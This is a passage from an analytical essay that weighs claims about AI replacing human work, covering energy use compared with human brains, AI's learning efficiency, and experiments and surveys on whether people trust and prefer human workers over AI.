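Comparisons of paid work often use much wider boundaries. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of ChatGPT and a human writer. For ChatGPT, they divided the emissions from training GPT-3 by an assumed 300 million queries and added an informal online estimate of what each query emits, which gave 2.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per query. For the human writer, they took the average American's total emissions, about 15 tonnes a year, and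 calculated the share for the 50 minutes needed to write a 250-word page, which gave 1,400 grams.

They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person, depending on the chatbot and on whether the writer lives in the United States or India. For illustrations, which they assumed take a person 3.2 hours, they found that AI emits 310 to 2,900 times less.

The writer still heats her house when a chatbot takes over her page, so most of the 1,400 grams would enter the atmosphere anyway. If a query produces one page, the American writer's emissions are about 640 times ChatGPT's. Counting only her laptop, which she can switch off, leaves 27 grams, or about 12 times the same ChatGPT figure. Counting only her brain, as if it ran on electricity from the American grid, leaves about 7 grams, or roughly 3 times that figure.

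*Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, a post on the website of the industrial ecology society IS4IE, criticises how Tomlinson and colleagues assessed the whole life cycle, but not their results. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* describes a wider debate about the study among AI researchers.

A person also has to request the page and check it. By the study's method, the minute an American spends typing the request and waiting accounts for 30 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, far more than the chatbot's answer. Spending another 25 minutes correcting the page would cancel half of the supposed saving. Tomlinson and colleagues left revision out because people revise their own writing too.

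For software, language models may emit more than people do. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier work by its author, who found that language models probably emit about ten times as much as manual development on comparable tasks. The author also warns that the tools for estimating emissions are very limited. Programs that write software often produce and test many versions, so the energy used by a single query may be a poor measure of their total use.

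### Twenty years of food

In February 2026 an interviewer at a summit in India asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the electricity that AI uses. According to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". He said this takes 20 years of life and food, and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thought the fair comparison was how much energy a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and that AI had "probably" caught up by that measure.

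Altman's own figure partly supports him. In June 2025 he said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about a minute, and many questions take a person longer to answer. But he gave this figure before OpenAI released GPT-5, and an average doesn't show how much energy a long piece of reasoning uses. In *Declaraţia ciudată a lui Sam Altman*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 repeats a question from the website Futurism, which asked why companies don't publish their energy bills if AI is so efficient.

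Other critics objected to the comparison itself. Dagens' *ChatGPT boss criticized after controversial AI efficiency comments* quotes the technology executive Sridhar Vembu, who did not want to see a piece of technology equated with a human being. This moral objection also affects how the energy should be counted. Parents don't raise children to get questions answered, and the children would eat whether or not they ever solved a mathematics problem, so it is doubtful that their food should count toward the energy used for their later work.

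Even if it does count, training a model takes far more energy than raising one person. Planet Earth and Beyond calculates that a brain, at 12 watts, uses about 2.1 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years, or 0.16% of the 1,287 MWh used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Altman spoke of food, which powers the whole body and not only the brain. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, a person's food over 20 years contains about 17 MWh, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as there is in the food that about 76 people eat in 20 years.

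Newer models take more energy to train. Litowitz and colleagues say that one training run for a leading model may use tens of gigawatt-hours. A run of 50 gigawatt-hours would match the energy in 20 years of food for about 2,900 people. Including heating, transport and industry, Americans use roughly 80 megawatt-hours each per year, or 1.6 gigawatt-hours in 20 years, so the same run would use as much energy as raising about 30 Americans to age 20.

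However, a developer can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning. If 500 million people used the model, the training would take 100 Wh per user, about what a human body uses in an hour. But companies often replace a model within months, whereas an educated adult may work for 40 years. The figure for one training run also leaves out the energy used for failed runs and experiments. Even so, the training energy per user is small for a popular model, though it remains large for a model with few users.

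### How close either is to the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Litowitz and colleagues allow 12 bits for a token, which gives a minimum of $3.4 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. A typical model uses 1.8 joules, about $5 \times 10^{19}$ times as much.

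That ratio exaggerates how much energy engineers could save, because 12 bits are enough to record which token the model chose but not to compute the choice. Generating a token takes roughly a trillion arithmetic operations. If each operation erased 16 bits, the minimum energy per token would be about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ joules, and today's models would use about 40 million times as much. Computers could in principle use even less than this minimum by avoiding erasure, but nobody has built a practical, large-scale machine that does this.

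Brains aren't near the limit either. Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply that each signal across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, uses between 0.03 and 0.3 trillionths of a joule. That is 10 million to 100 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. This limit doesn't favour living tissue over silicon.

Olin-Ammentorp also compared how much brains and AI chips compute per watt. A brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 AI chips performed fewer than 3.5 trillion multiplications per second per watt, but some that work with numbers only a few bits long reached that figure. This suggests that the hardware gap is narrowing, though it doesn't show which is better, because a multiplication is only a crude stand-in for what a synapse does.

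The brain has a clearer advantage in memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of those chips. Synapses also store information where they use it, while chips have to move parameters between memory and processor, which is why they need to process inputs in batches. Olin-Ammentorp therefore urges engineers to look for cheap, dense memory close to the processor instead of only making each multiplication more efficient.

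### Learning from fewer words

The efficiency claim is also about data. Alex Warstadt and colleagues estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At two tokens a word, that is 7.5 trillion words, or about 75,000 times the upper limit estimated for a child.

In 2023 Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge to see what models could learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants could train a model on 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. In one test, a model has to choose between two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The winning model, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel at the University of Oslo, did about as well on this test as Llama 2, which Meta had trained on two trillion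 tokens, but it did worse than Llama 2 on tests of understanding.

So a neural network doesn't need trillions of words to learn most of English grammar. But the Oslo model had gone through its text hundreds of times, while a child usually hears a sentence once. It used less data but more computing per word, and in the 2024 challenge entries generally scored better the more computing they used. The organisers later limited entrants to ten passes through the text. Researchers have also tried to imitate childhood more closely. Most attempts to start with simple sentences and work up to harder ones brought little benefit, and in 2024 no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

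None of these small models can solve AIME problems or write useful software, and nobody has shown how to train a broadly capable model on 100 million words. Models therefore remain substantially less sample-efficient than people.

Defenders of AI reply that children get much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through her eyes than the largest language models get from text. But children blind from birth also learn to speak, so visual data can't be the main reason children need so few words. Blind children still have touch, movement and people who respond to them, which may help a great deal.

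Altman's remark about evolution suggests another reply, that our ancestors did much of the learning for us. Whatever they learned had to pass through the genome, which has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. This is far less than the synapses of one brain can store, so genes can't contain a finished body of knowledge. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genes contain compact rules for wiring a brain, which give animals useful behaviour at birth and let them learn other things quickly.

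On this view, evolution's role was more like designing a network than like training it on trillions of words. That helps explain why children learn so fast, but the machines' slower learning is still a weakness. The comparison suggests that a much better way of learning exists and that engineers have yet to find it.

A program that needs far more practice than a person can still outperform people if it can get that practice quickly. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The program then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Developers can use the same approach for any task where a computer can check the result, such as writing proofs or software.

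Poor sample efficiency matters much more when examples are expensive, as with recordings of robots at work, or when few exist. A model can't train on a million cases of a disease if doctors have only ever seen 50. But a trained model may not have to learn the disease from scratch, because it can use what it has already learned about medicine, much as a doctor would. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that recent models have also become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience.

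### A barrier or a price?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of replacing human thinking. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 85 Wh that the least efficient successful model used for an AIME answer would cost 1.7 cents, while twelve minutes of work at the American federal minimum wage costs $1.45. The chips cost more than the power. Yang and Armour estimate that matching the output of one workstation chip takes $24,000 to $34,000 of hardware and $500 to $1,700 of electricity a year.

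Prices have also fallen quickly. Litowitz and colleagues cite a calculation that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024. Some of the fall comes from competition between companies, which saves no energy, but efficiency has improved too. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested models small enough to run on a personal computer and found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, more because of better models than better chips. Accuracy per joule, which also rises when answers come faster, rose 18-fold.

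Yang and Armour, by contrast, found no clear trend in energy per point scored among the models they tested. New models scored higher, but those that reasoned at length also tended to use more energy. The two results are compatible, because developers can use efficiency gains either to save energy or to do harder work. Yang and Armour also tested few models from before mid-2025, and the most efficient models they found were 5 to 32 times as efficient as the oldest, depending on the hardware.

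AI may use more electricity overall even as it becomes cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased England's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile in more industries. Litowitz and colleagues expect AI's electricity use to grow in the same way. They cite estimates that AI used 53 to 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024 and will use 165 to 326 by 2028. The highest 2028 estimate would be about 7% of the country's electricity supply.

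Spread over a year, 326 terawatt-hours is a steady 37 gigawatts, enough for 1.9 billion brains at 20 watts each. If AI needed 17 times as much energy as a person's brain for the same work, as the least efficient model in the AIME table did, that electricity would still support as much work as about 110 million brains working day and night. This assumes that all the electricity goes to answering questions and that other work is no harder for machines than contest mathematics, and neither assumption is quite true. But the margin is wide enough to make Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion, that a superintelligence would need orders of magnitude more energy than industrialised nations have, look doubtful unless its work is vastly more demanding.

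The strong version of the efficiency claim therefore fails for the work that AI already does, since AI does it on existing power supplies. Some weaker versions hold up, because brains are still much better at learning from few examples and at working alone on little power. This favours people where data are scarce or a machine has to carry its own computer. Elsewhere, inefficiency mainly limits how much AI society can run at once. Developers can buy chips faster than utilities can build power lines, so the supply of electricity could slow the spread of a system that already costs less per task than a person.

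## Experiments: do people trust and prefer humans?

Customers may reject a machine even if it does a job well for less than a person's wage. They may doubt that it is good enough, or they may want a human even when they are sure the machine is just as good, which is an intrinsic preference for humans. Doubts about competence should fade if machines keep improving and people see them do well, but an intrinsic preference could last however good the machines become. The trust claim therefore depends mostly on that preference.

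### Telling doubt from preference

Someone who says she wants a human doctor could have either reason, so asking her preference isn't enough to tell which. Researchers often show all participants the same poem, telling half that a person wrote it and half that a machine did. Any systematic difference between the groups must then come from the label. But a label can also change how good people expect a product to be, so the comparison is cleaner if they try the product before judging it.

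Participants lose nothing by giving a poem a low rating. To measure a label's value in money, economists often ask each participant the most she would pay for a product, then draw a price at random. If the price is below her limit, she buys the product at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Her limit affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by stating it honestly.

A stronger design uses products from both sources and shows them to some buyers with labels and to others without. Let $A$ and $H$ be the average offers for machine-made and human-made products. The intrinsic preference $\pi$ is then the amount by which labels shrink the machine's lead:

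$$\pi = (A_{\text{no label}} - H_{\text{no label}}) - (A_{\text{label}} - H_{\text{label}})$$

If machine-made products lead by 10 cents without labels and by 4 cents with them, $\pi$ is 6 cents. Most label studies don't allow this calculation because all their items come from one source, usually a person, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. They also tend to rely on what participants report afterwards, which can't show whether a label changes what people perceive or only what they are willing to say.

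### Distrust of a machine's judgment

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a human. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

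The choice affected what participants earned, so this is good evidence that people act on their distrust. But participants who hadn't watched the algorithm were more willing to rely on it, which suggests that seeing it make errors put people off, not just knowing it was a machine. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

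Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The weight they gave the advice is

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

In one of Logg's experiments, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought the same advice came from other people. National security experts relied less on the algorithm than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, so these results are compatible with the finding that people avoid algorithms after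 seeing them make mistakes.

People resisted machines more strongly in medicine. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported that 40% of students signed up for a free stress assessment when a doctor would make the diagnosis, but only about 27% did when a computer would. The researchers had told both groups that the assessment was equally accurate. Further experiments suggested that people expected a machine to treat them as an average patient and overlook what was unusual about them. Resistance weakened when the researchers described the machine's care as tailored to the individual. This looks more like doubt about the machine's competence than an intrinsic preference for humans, since a machine can be accurate on average and still be wrong about an unusual patient.

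*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, supports this reading. It combines the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred a human. For example, people readily turn to AI for stock forecasts, but many want a doctor to diagnose skin cancer even if the AI is more accurate (MIT Sloan, 2025).

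On average, people's resistance to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a mean difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI option about 56% of the time. They consider this resistance strongly dependent on context, quick to change and often a product of how researchers study it.

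### What people say about a story and what they pay

Creative work should be a good place to look for an intrinsic preference for humans, because many people value art partly for the person who made it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written but that they described as representative of the author Jason Brown's writing. Half of the participants were told that ChatGPT wrote the story, while the rest could reasonably assume that Brown did. The story broke off just before a professor answered a student's email. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it.

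The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, and ratings of authenticity and literary merit fell especially sharply. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and both groups spent about the same time reading. The label made almost no difference to the offers even among the nearly 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing.

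The gap between ratings and payments is less striking than it seems. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, the drop in ratings should have reduced offers by only about 1.3 cents. The experiment could not rule out a reduction that small, only one of more than two or three cents. Participants had also read half the story, and many may have wanted to know how it ended, whereas a bookshop customer might never start a story with an AI label.

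The result was different for music. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) played AI-generated and human-made songs to 1,248 German-speaking listeners and told only some of them which was which. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay the same for both kinds. Those who were told liked the AI songs less and would pay less for them. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), by the same researchers, attributes most of the drop to pop listeners. Their earlier experiment with 425 people, which used only electronic dance music, found no effect of the label. Pop fans may care more about who is singing.

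Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker held a laboratory auction of human-made and AI-generated pictures instead of asking people to name a price. According to their registration, *Valuing AI Art* (2024), they chose the pictures so that people couldn't tell which were AI-generated. They summed up the result in the title of their 2025 working paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

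They then planned a larger version with Timo Heinrich for the general public in Britain. In their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), each participant has £12 and bids on ten pictures, or on ten mugs printed with haiku, after learning whether a person or an AI created them. The highest of four bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid, so participants do best by bidding exactly what an item is worth to them. The researchers predicted lower bids for AI work despite their earlier result, and they chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence. In July 2026 the Hamburg University of Technology announced the new working paper, *A Silver Lining?*, without summarising its results.

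### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in which people competed with an AI to sell computer games. The three studies involved 1,025 people in the United States. In Study 1, each of 296 participants designed three games, starting from plain versions of classics such as Tetris and Pong. They asked a coding program running on Claude Opus 4.8 for changes, tried the result and asked for more changes, for three rounds in all.

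For the competing games, Conlon and Schwardmann asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the plain game more creative, engaging and fun. They passed its single reply to the same coding program. The AI was at a disadvantage because it could not test its game or improve on its first idea.

Participants then tried a game as customers and stated the most they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version. On average, they offered $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones.

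Professional experience did not close the gap. In Study 2, 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators made games in the same way, and 549 new customers judged them in Study 3. Professionals' games earned better ratings than amateurs' games, but customers still offered less for them than for the AI's games, which they rated as more fun, more creative and more polished. The AI's games may have done better partly because the AI supplied more ideas. Its single message to the coding program averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote an average of 89 words over all three rounds and amateurs wrote 60.

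The designers had not expected this. Amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea. Designers who had watched the AI work later made games that customers rated as more fun and creative, but were slightly less proud of their games.

To look for an intrinsic preference, Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers whether a human or an AI had designed each game. In Study 1, across both groups of customers, the gap between the offers favored the AI by 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them. This puts $\pi$ at 0.8 cents, which is not significantly different from zero.

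Without labels, customers could not tell which games were human-designed. They gave AI games a 59.3% chance of being human-designed and human games a 58.2% chance. Customers who saw the labels paid attention to them, later recalling the source of 92.8% of the games correctly. It also made no difference whether customers knew that their money would go to the human designer.

This is strong evidence against a large human premium for such games, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about six cents either way, so the experiment could have missed a preference worth several cents. The human designers all relied on an AI to write the code, so the experiment can't show what people would pay for a game made without AI, which may be what many of them mean by "human-made". Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to ordinary creative jobs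 more than to music or books, where a few stars earn most of the money.

### Where a human premium persists

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports other experiments, in which people rated creative writing lower when they thought an AI had written it or helped with it. This penalty persisted across kinds of writing and despite several attempts to reduce it. According to *The authenticity penalty* (2026), the research covers 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants. Because these experiments measured ratings, Abel and Johnson's doubt about whether ratings predict payment still applies.

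The largest effect is in visual art. In experiments described in Columbia Business School's *Beyond the Machine*, people valued art labelled as AI-made 62% lower than art labelled as human-made. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that the bias persisted even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. Art may be an unusual case, though. In 2021 Armin Granulo and colleagues found that the preference for human over robotic labour is stronger for products that people buy for what they symbolise.

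*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* compared advertisements and campaign messages written by professional content creators with ones written by ChatGPT. People who didn't know the source rated the AI's work higher. Knowing the source narrowed the AI's lead but did not reverse it. According to MIT Sloan, participants who knew the source gave human work extra credit but did not mark the AI's work down.

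Sales on two online marketplaces give conflicting evidence about whether buyers prefer human work. On CGTrader, which sells 3D models, about one in six products is AI-made, but these account for only 2.6% of sales, according to company figures in Fortune (2026). On average, an AI-made model there brings in less than a seventh of what a human-made one does. Buyers may want human work, or the AI models may simply be worse. Labeling AI work evidently isn't enough to guarantee human creators a market, though. A stock-image platform began requiring labels on AI images in December 2022, yet Stanford GSB reports that a study of 3.2 million images and 62,000 producers there found that AI images raised total sales and crowded out human creators.

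Labels may matter more where people suspect that AI work is passing as human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a "Replicant Effect", in which readers distrust AI writing when they believe that some of what they see is human and some isn't. In an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, an AI label lowered trust only when participants thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Without labels, people often credit humans for work they like. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that participants tended to think a person had made their favourite pictures, whatever the real source. Reliable labels might therefore reveal a hidden premium for human work, but participants in that study didn't have to buy anything.

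### Comfort and therapy

Part of the value of sympathy is that someone else cares, whereas a customer can enjoy a game without caring about its designer. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by a person or an AI. They labeled each reply as coming from a person or an AI, independently of who had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written to them.

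Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants found AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when the replies were labelled as human-written. The effect was weaker if participants even suspected that a human had used AI to write the reply. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. When participants wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human over an AI.

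The replies were equally well written under both labels, so poor wording can't explain this preference. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest evidence of an intrinsic preference for humans. The result recalls Jefferson's complaint that a machine's sonnet would lack feeling, but here the missing feeling affects what the recipient gets. A better model can write a kinder message, but it can't make the recipient believe that a person cared enough to write it.

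People can still benefit from a program they know is a machine. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they trained to provide therapy. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and gave 106 of them, chosen at random, access to it for four weeks while the other 104 waited. On average, symptoms fell by 51% for users with depression and 31% for those with anxiety, substantially more than in the waiting group. Users spent about six hours with the program and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

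The waiting group received nothing, so the trial can't show whether Therabot works as well as a person. People who enter a chatbot trial are probably also more open to machines than other patients. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Even so, the results count against the idea that people will confide only in a human, which was part of Lee's case for human lawyers and therapists.

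### Persuasion

People don't have to prefer AI to humans to be persuaded by it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real money, so the AI affected what people did as well as what they said.

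Labeling arguments as AI-written seems to do little to make them less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which shifted support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the arguments made no significant difference to this shift, although most participants believed the label. The result may not apply to comfort, which depends partly on who offers it in a way that the quality of an argument does not.

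These findings weaken the trust claim for sales, fundraising and campaigning, where the employer chooses whether a person or a machine does the persuading and mainly wants results. They matter less where the customer chooses, since she may refuse to talk to a machine that would have persuaded her.

### Long relationships and high stakes

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and a wrong choice cost participants a dollar or less. Parents hire a nanny for years and must rely on her when they aren't there. A client may tell her lawyer the truth only after several meetings. An online experiment can't reproduce trust that grows this way, or show whether a program that comforts someone today will still do so after a year.

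In a longer trial in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers did not set how much each person used it, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

High stakes could make people more or less willing to trust a machine. Someone facing an operation has more reason to choose the most accurate surgeon, human or not, but also more reason to want a person who will answer for a mistake. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Participants objected partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. But the cases were hypothetical, so nobody's treatment or freedom depended on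 the answers.

In a rare test with real consequences, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose an AI voice program over a human recruiter. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 12% more likely to receive an offer. Some may have chosen the AI because it was available immediately. Human recruiters still made every hiring decision, so the experiment did not test whether applicants would trust an AI to make it.

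## Surveys and use: what people say they want and what they do

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, and about half are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February said they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. In 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 33% said they had used one. In the same February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. In June, Pew surveyed another 3,488 adults, and 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS, which collected the data.

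Many people use chatbots and also expect AI to harm society. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users, and they are also the most likely to expect harm (48%).

### Medicine and emotional support

Estimates of how many people consult chatbots about their health depend on how the question is worded. In February, 20% told Pew that they used chatbots to get medical advice. In June, Pew listed eight possible reasons for consulting one about health, such as understanding lab results or deciding whether to see a doctor, and 34% said yes to at least one. Overall chatbot use barely grew between the two surveys, reaching 51% in Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026), so the wording probably explains most of the difference. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 95% of those who used chatbots for health found the information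 at least somewhat helpful.

People are warier when a doctor uses AI to treat them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about this use of AI, and 63% wanted more say in whether AI is used. Willingness to accept AI in care may be falling. HealthDay (2026) describes a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024.

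People seem most reluctant to rely on AI when a decision could hurt them. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) asked 1,000 adults in May which tasks they would trust only a human provider to do. About 63% chose adjusting their medicines, and a majority chose emotional support. Some of this reluctance may come from doubts about AI's accuracy rather than an intrinsic preference for humans.

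Opinions about using chatbots for emotional support are even more negative. In Pew's June survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. Among adults under 30, 49% expected more harm than help. Yet this age group uses chatbots for emotional support more than older people do, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Some young people may use them despite their doubts, or think that the harm falls on others.

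### Which tasks people would hand over

General questions about AI don't show what people would let it do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person judged one task from each area. For the main question, participants assumed that an AI system could do the whole task and answered "how much of the task would you want it to do?" on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). They also named the most they would pay per month for the service.

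| Area of life | Average amount for AI (0–4) | Median monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $2 |

Participants were unusually reluctant to delegate mental health tasks to AI, and 32% wanted it to do none of the task. They would delegate about as much of their physical health as of their work. Willingness to delegate is also a poor guide to willingness to pay. Participants most wanted help with travel but offered to pay little for it, and they offered the most for help at work.

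Everyone in the sample had used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public would probably delegate less. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people would hand over. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to hand over less, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of trust.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final decision. One participant, for example, wanted it to find appointment times but ask before booking. The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. But participants were asked how the AI should do the task, so those who took their own control for granted had no reason to mention it.

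*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with a similar ambiguity, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. For each task, workers imagined a system that could do it completely and rated how much they wanted the system to do it for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks overall, but for only 17.1% in arts, design and media. Workers' main reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

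For 47.5% of the tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for keeping control. However, workers were asked how much collaboration each task would *need*, so they may have thought AI was less capable than the experts did. The workers answered between January and May 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now.

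In recorded interviews, 28% of the workers voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI. The main concern was accuracy or reliability for 45% of this group, job loss for 23%, and the lack of human qualities for 16%, which is less than 5% of all the workers. Customers may see it differently, though, and employers will usually decide which tasks to automate.

### Why people use what they don't trust

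Chatbots have spread quickly despite these doubts. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Wheeler and colleagues, found that more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations were unrelated to work and that only about 2% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. These results suggest that most people don't use a chatbot as a confidant.

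People can use AI without trusting it. The clearest evidence is a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, conducted from October to December 2025 and reported in Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, a third trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and the rest did neither. Only 4% strongly trusted it.

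Some of these users had no alternative. Sixteen percent said they had used AI because they couldn't reach a provider, and 14% because they couldn't pay for a visit. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they couldn't pay, compared with 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. Many questions also had low stakes, since 59% of users had asked about nutrition or exercise. Many users could also check the answers against a doctor's advice, because 59% had used AI before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards.

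Other people relied on AI much more heavily, with 14% of recent users skipping a doctor's visit because of what it told them. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which doesn't seem to fit their other figures. West Health (2026), which sponsored the survey, estimates that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Either number is large enough to show that AI sometimes replaces a doctor, but the survey doesn't show how many of those people would have preferred to see one.

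People can also receive AI care without choosing it, and their preference for humans can't limit AI's use if they don't know when to object. In Pew's June survey, 46% of adults didn't know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 53% thought they had little or no say in its use.

### Fear of driverless cars

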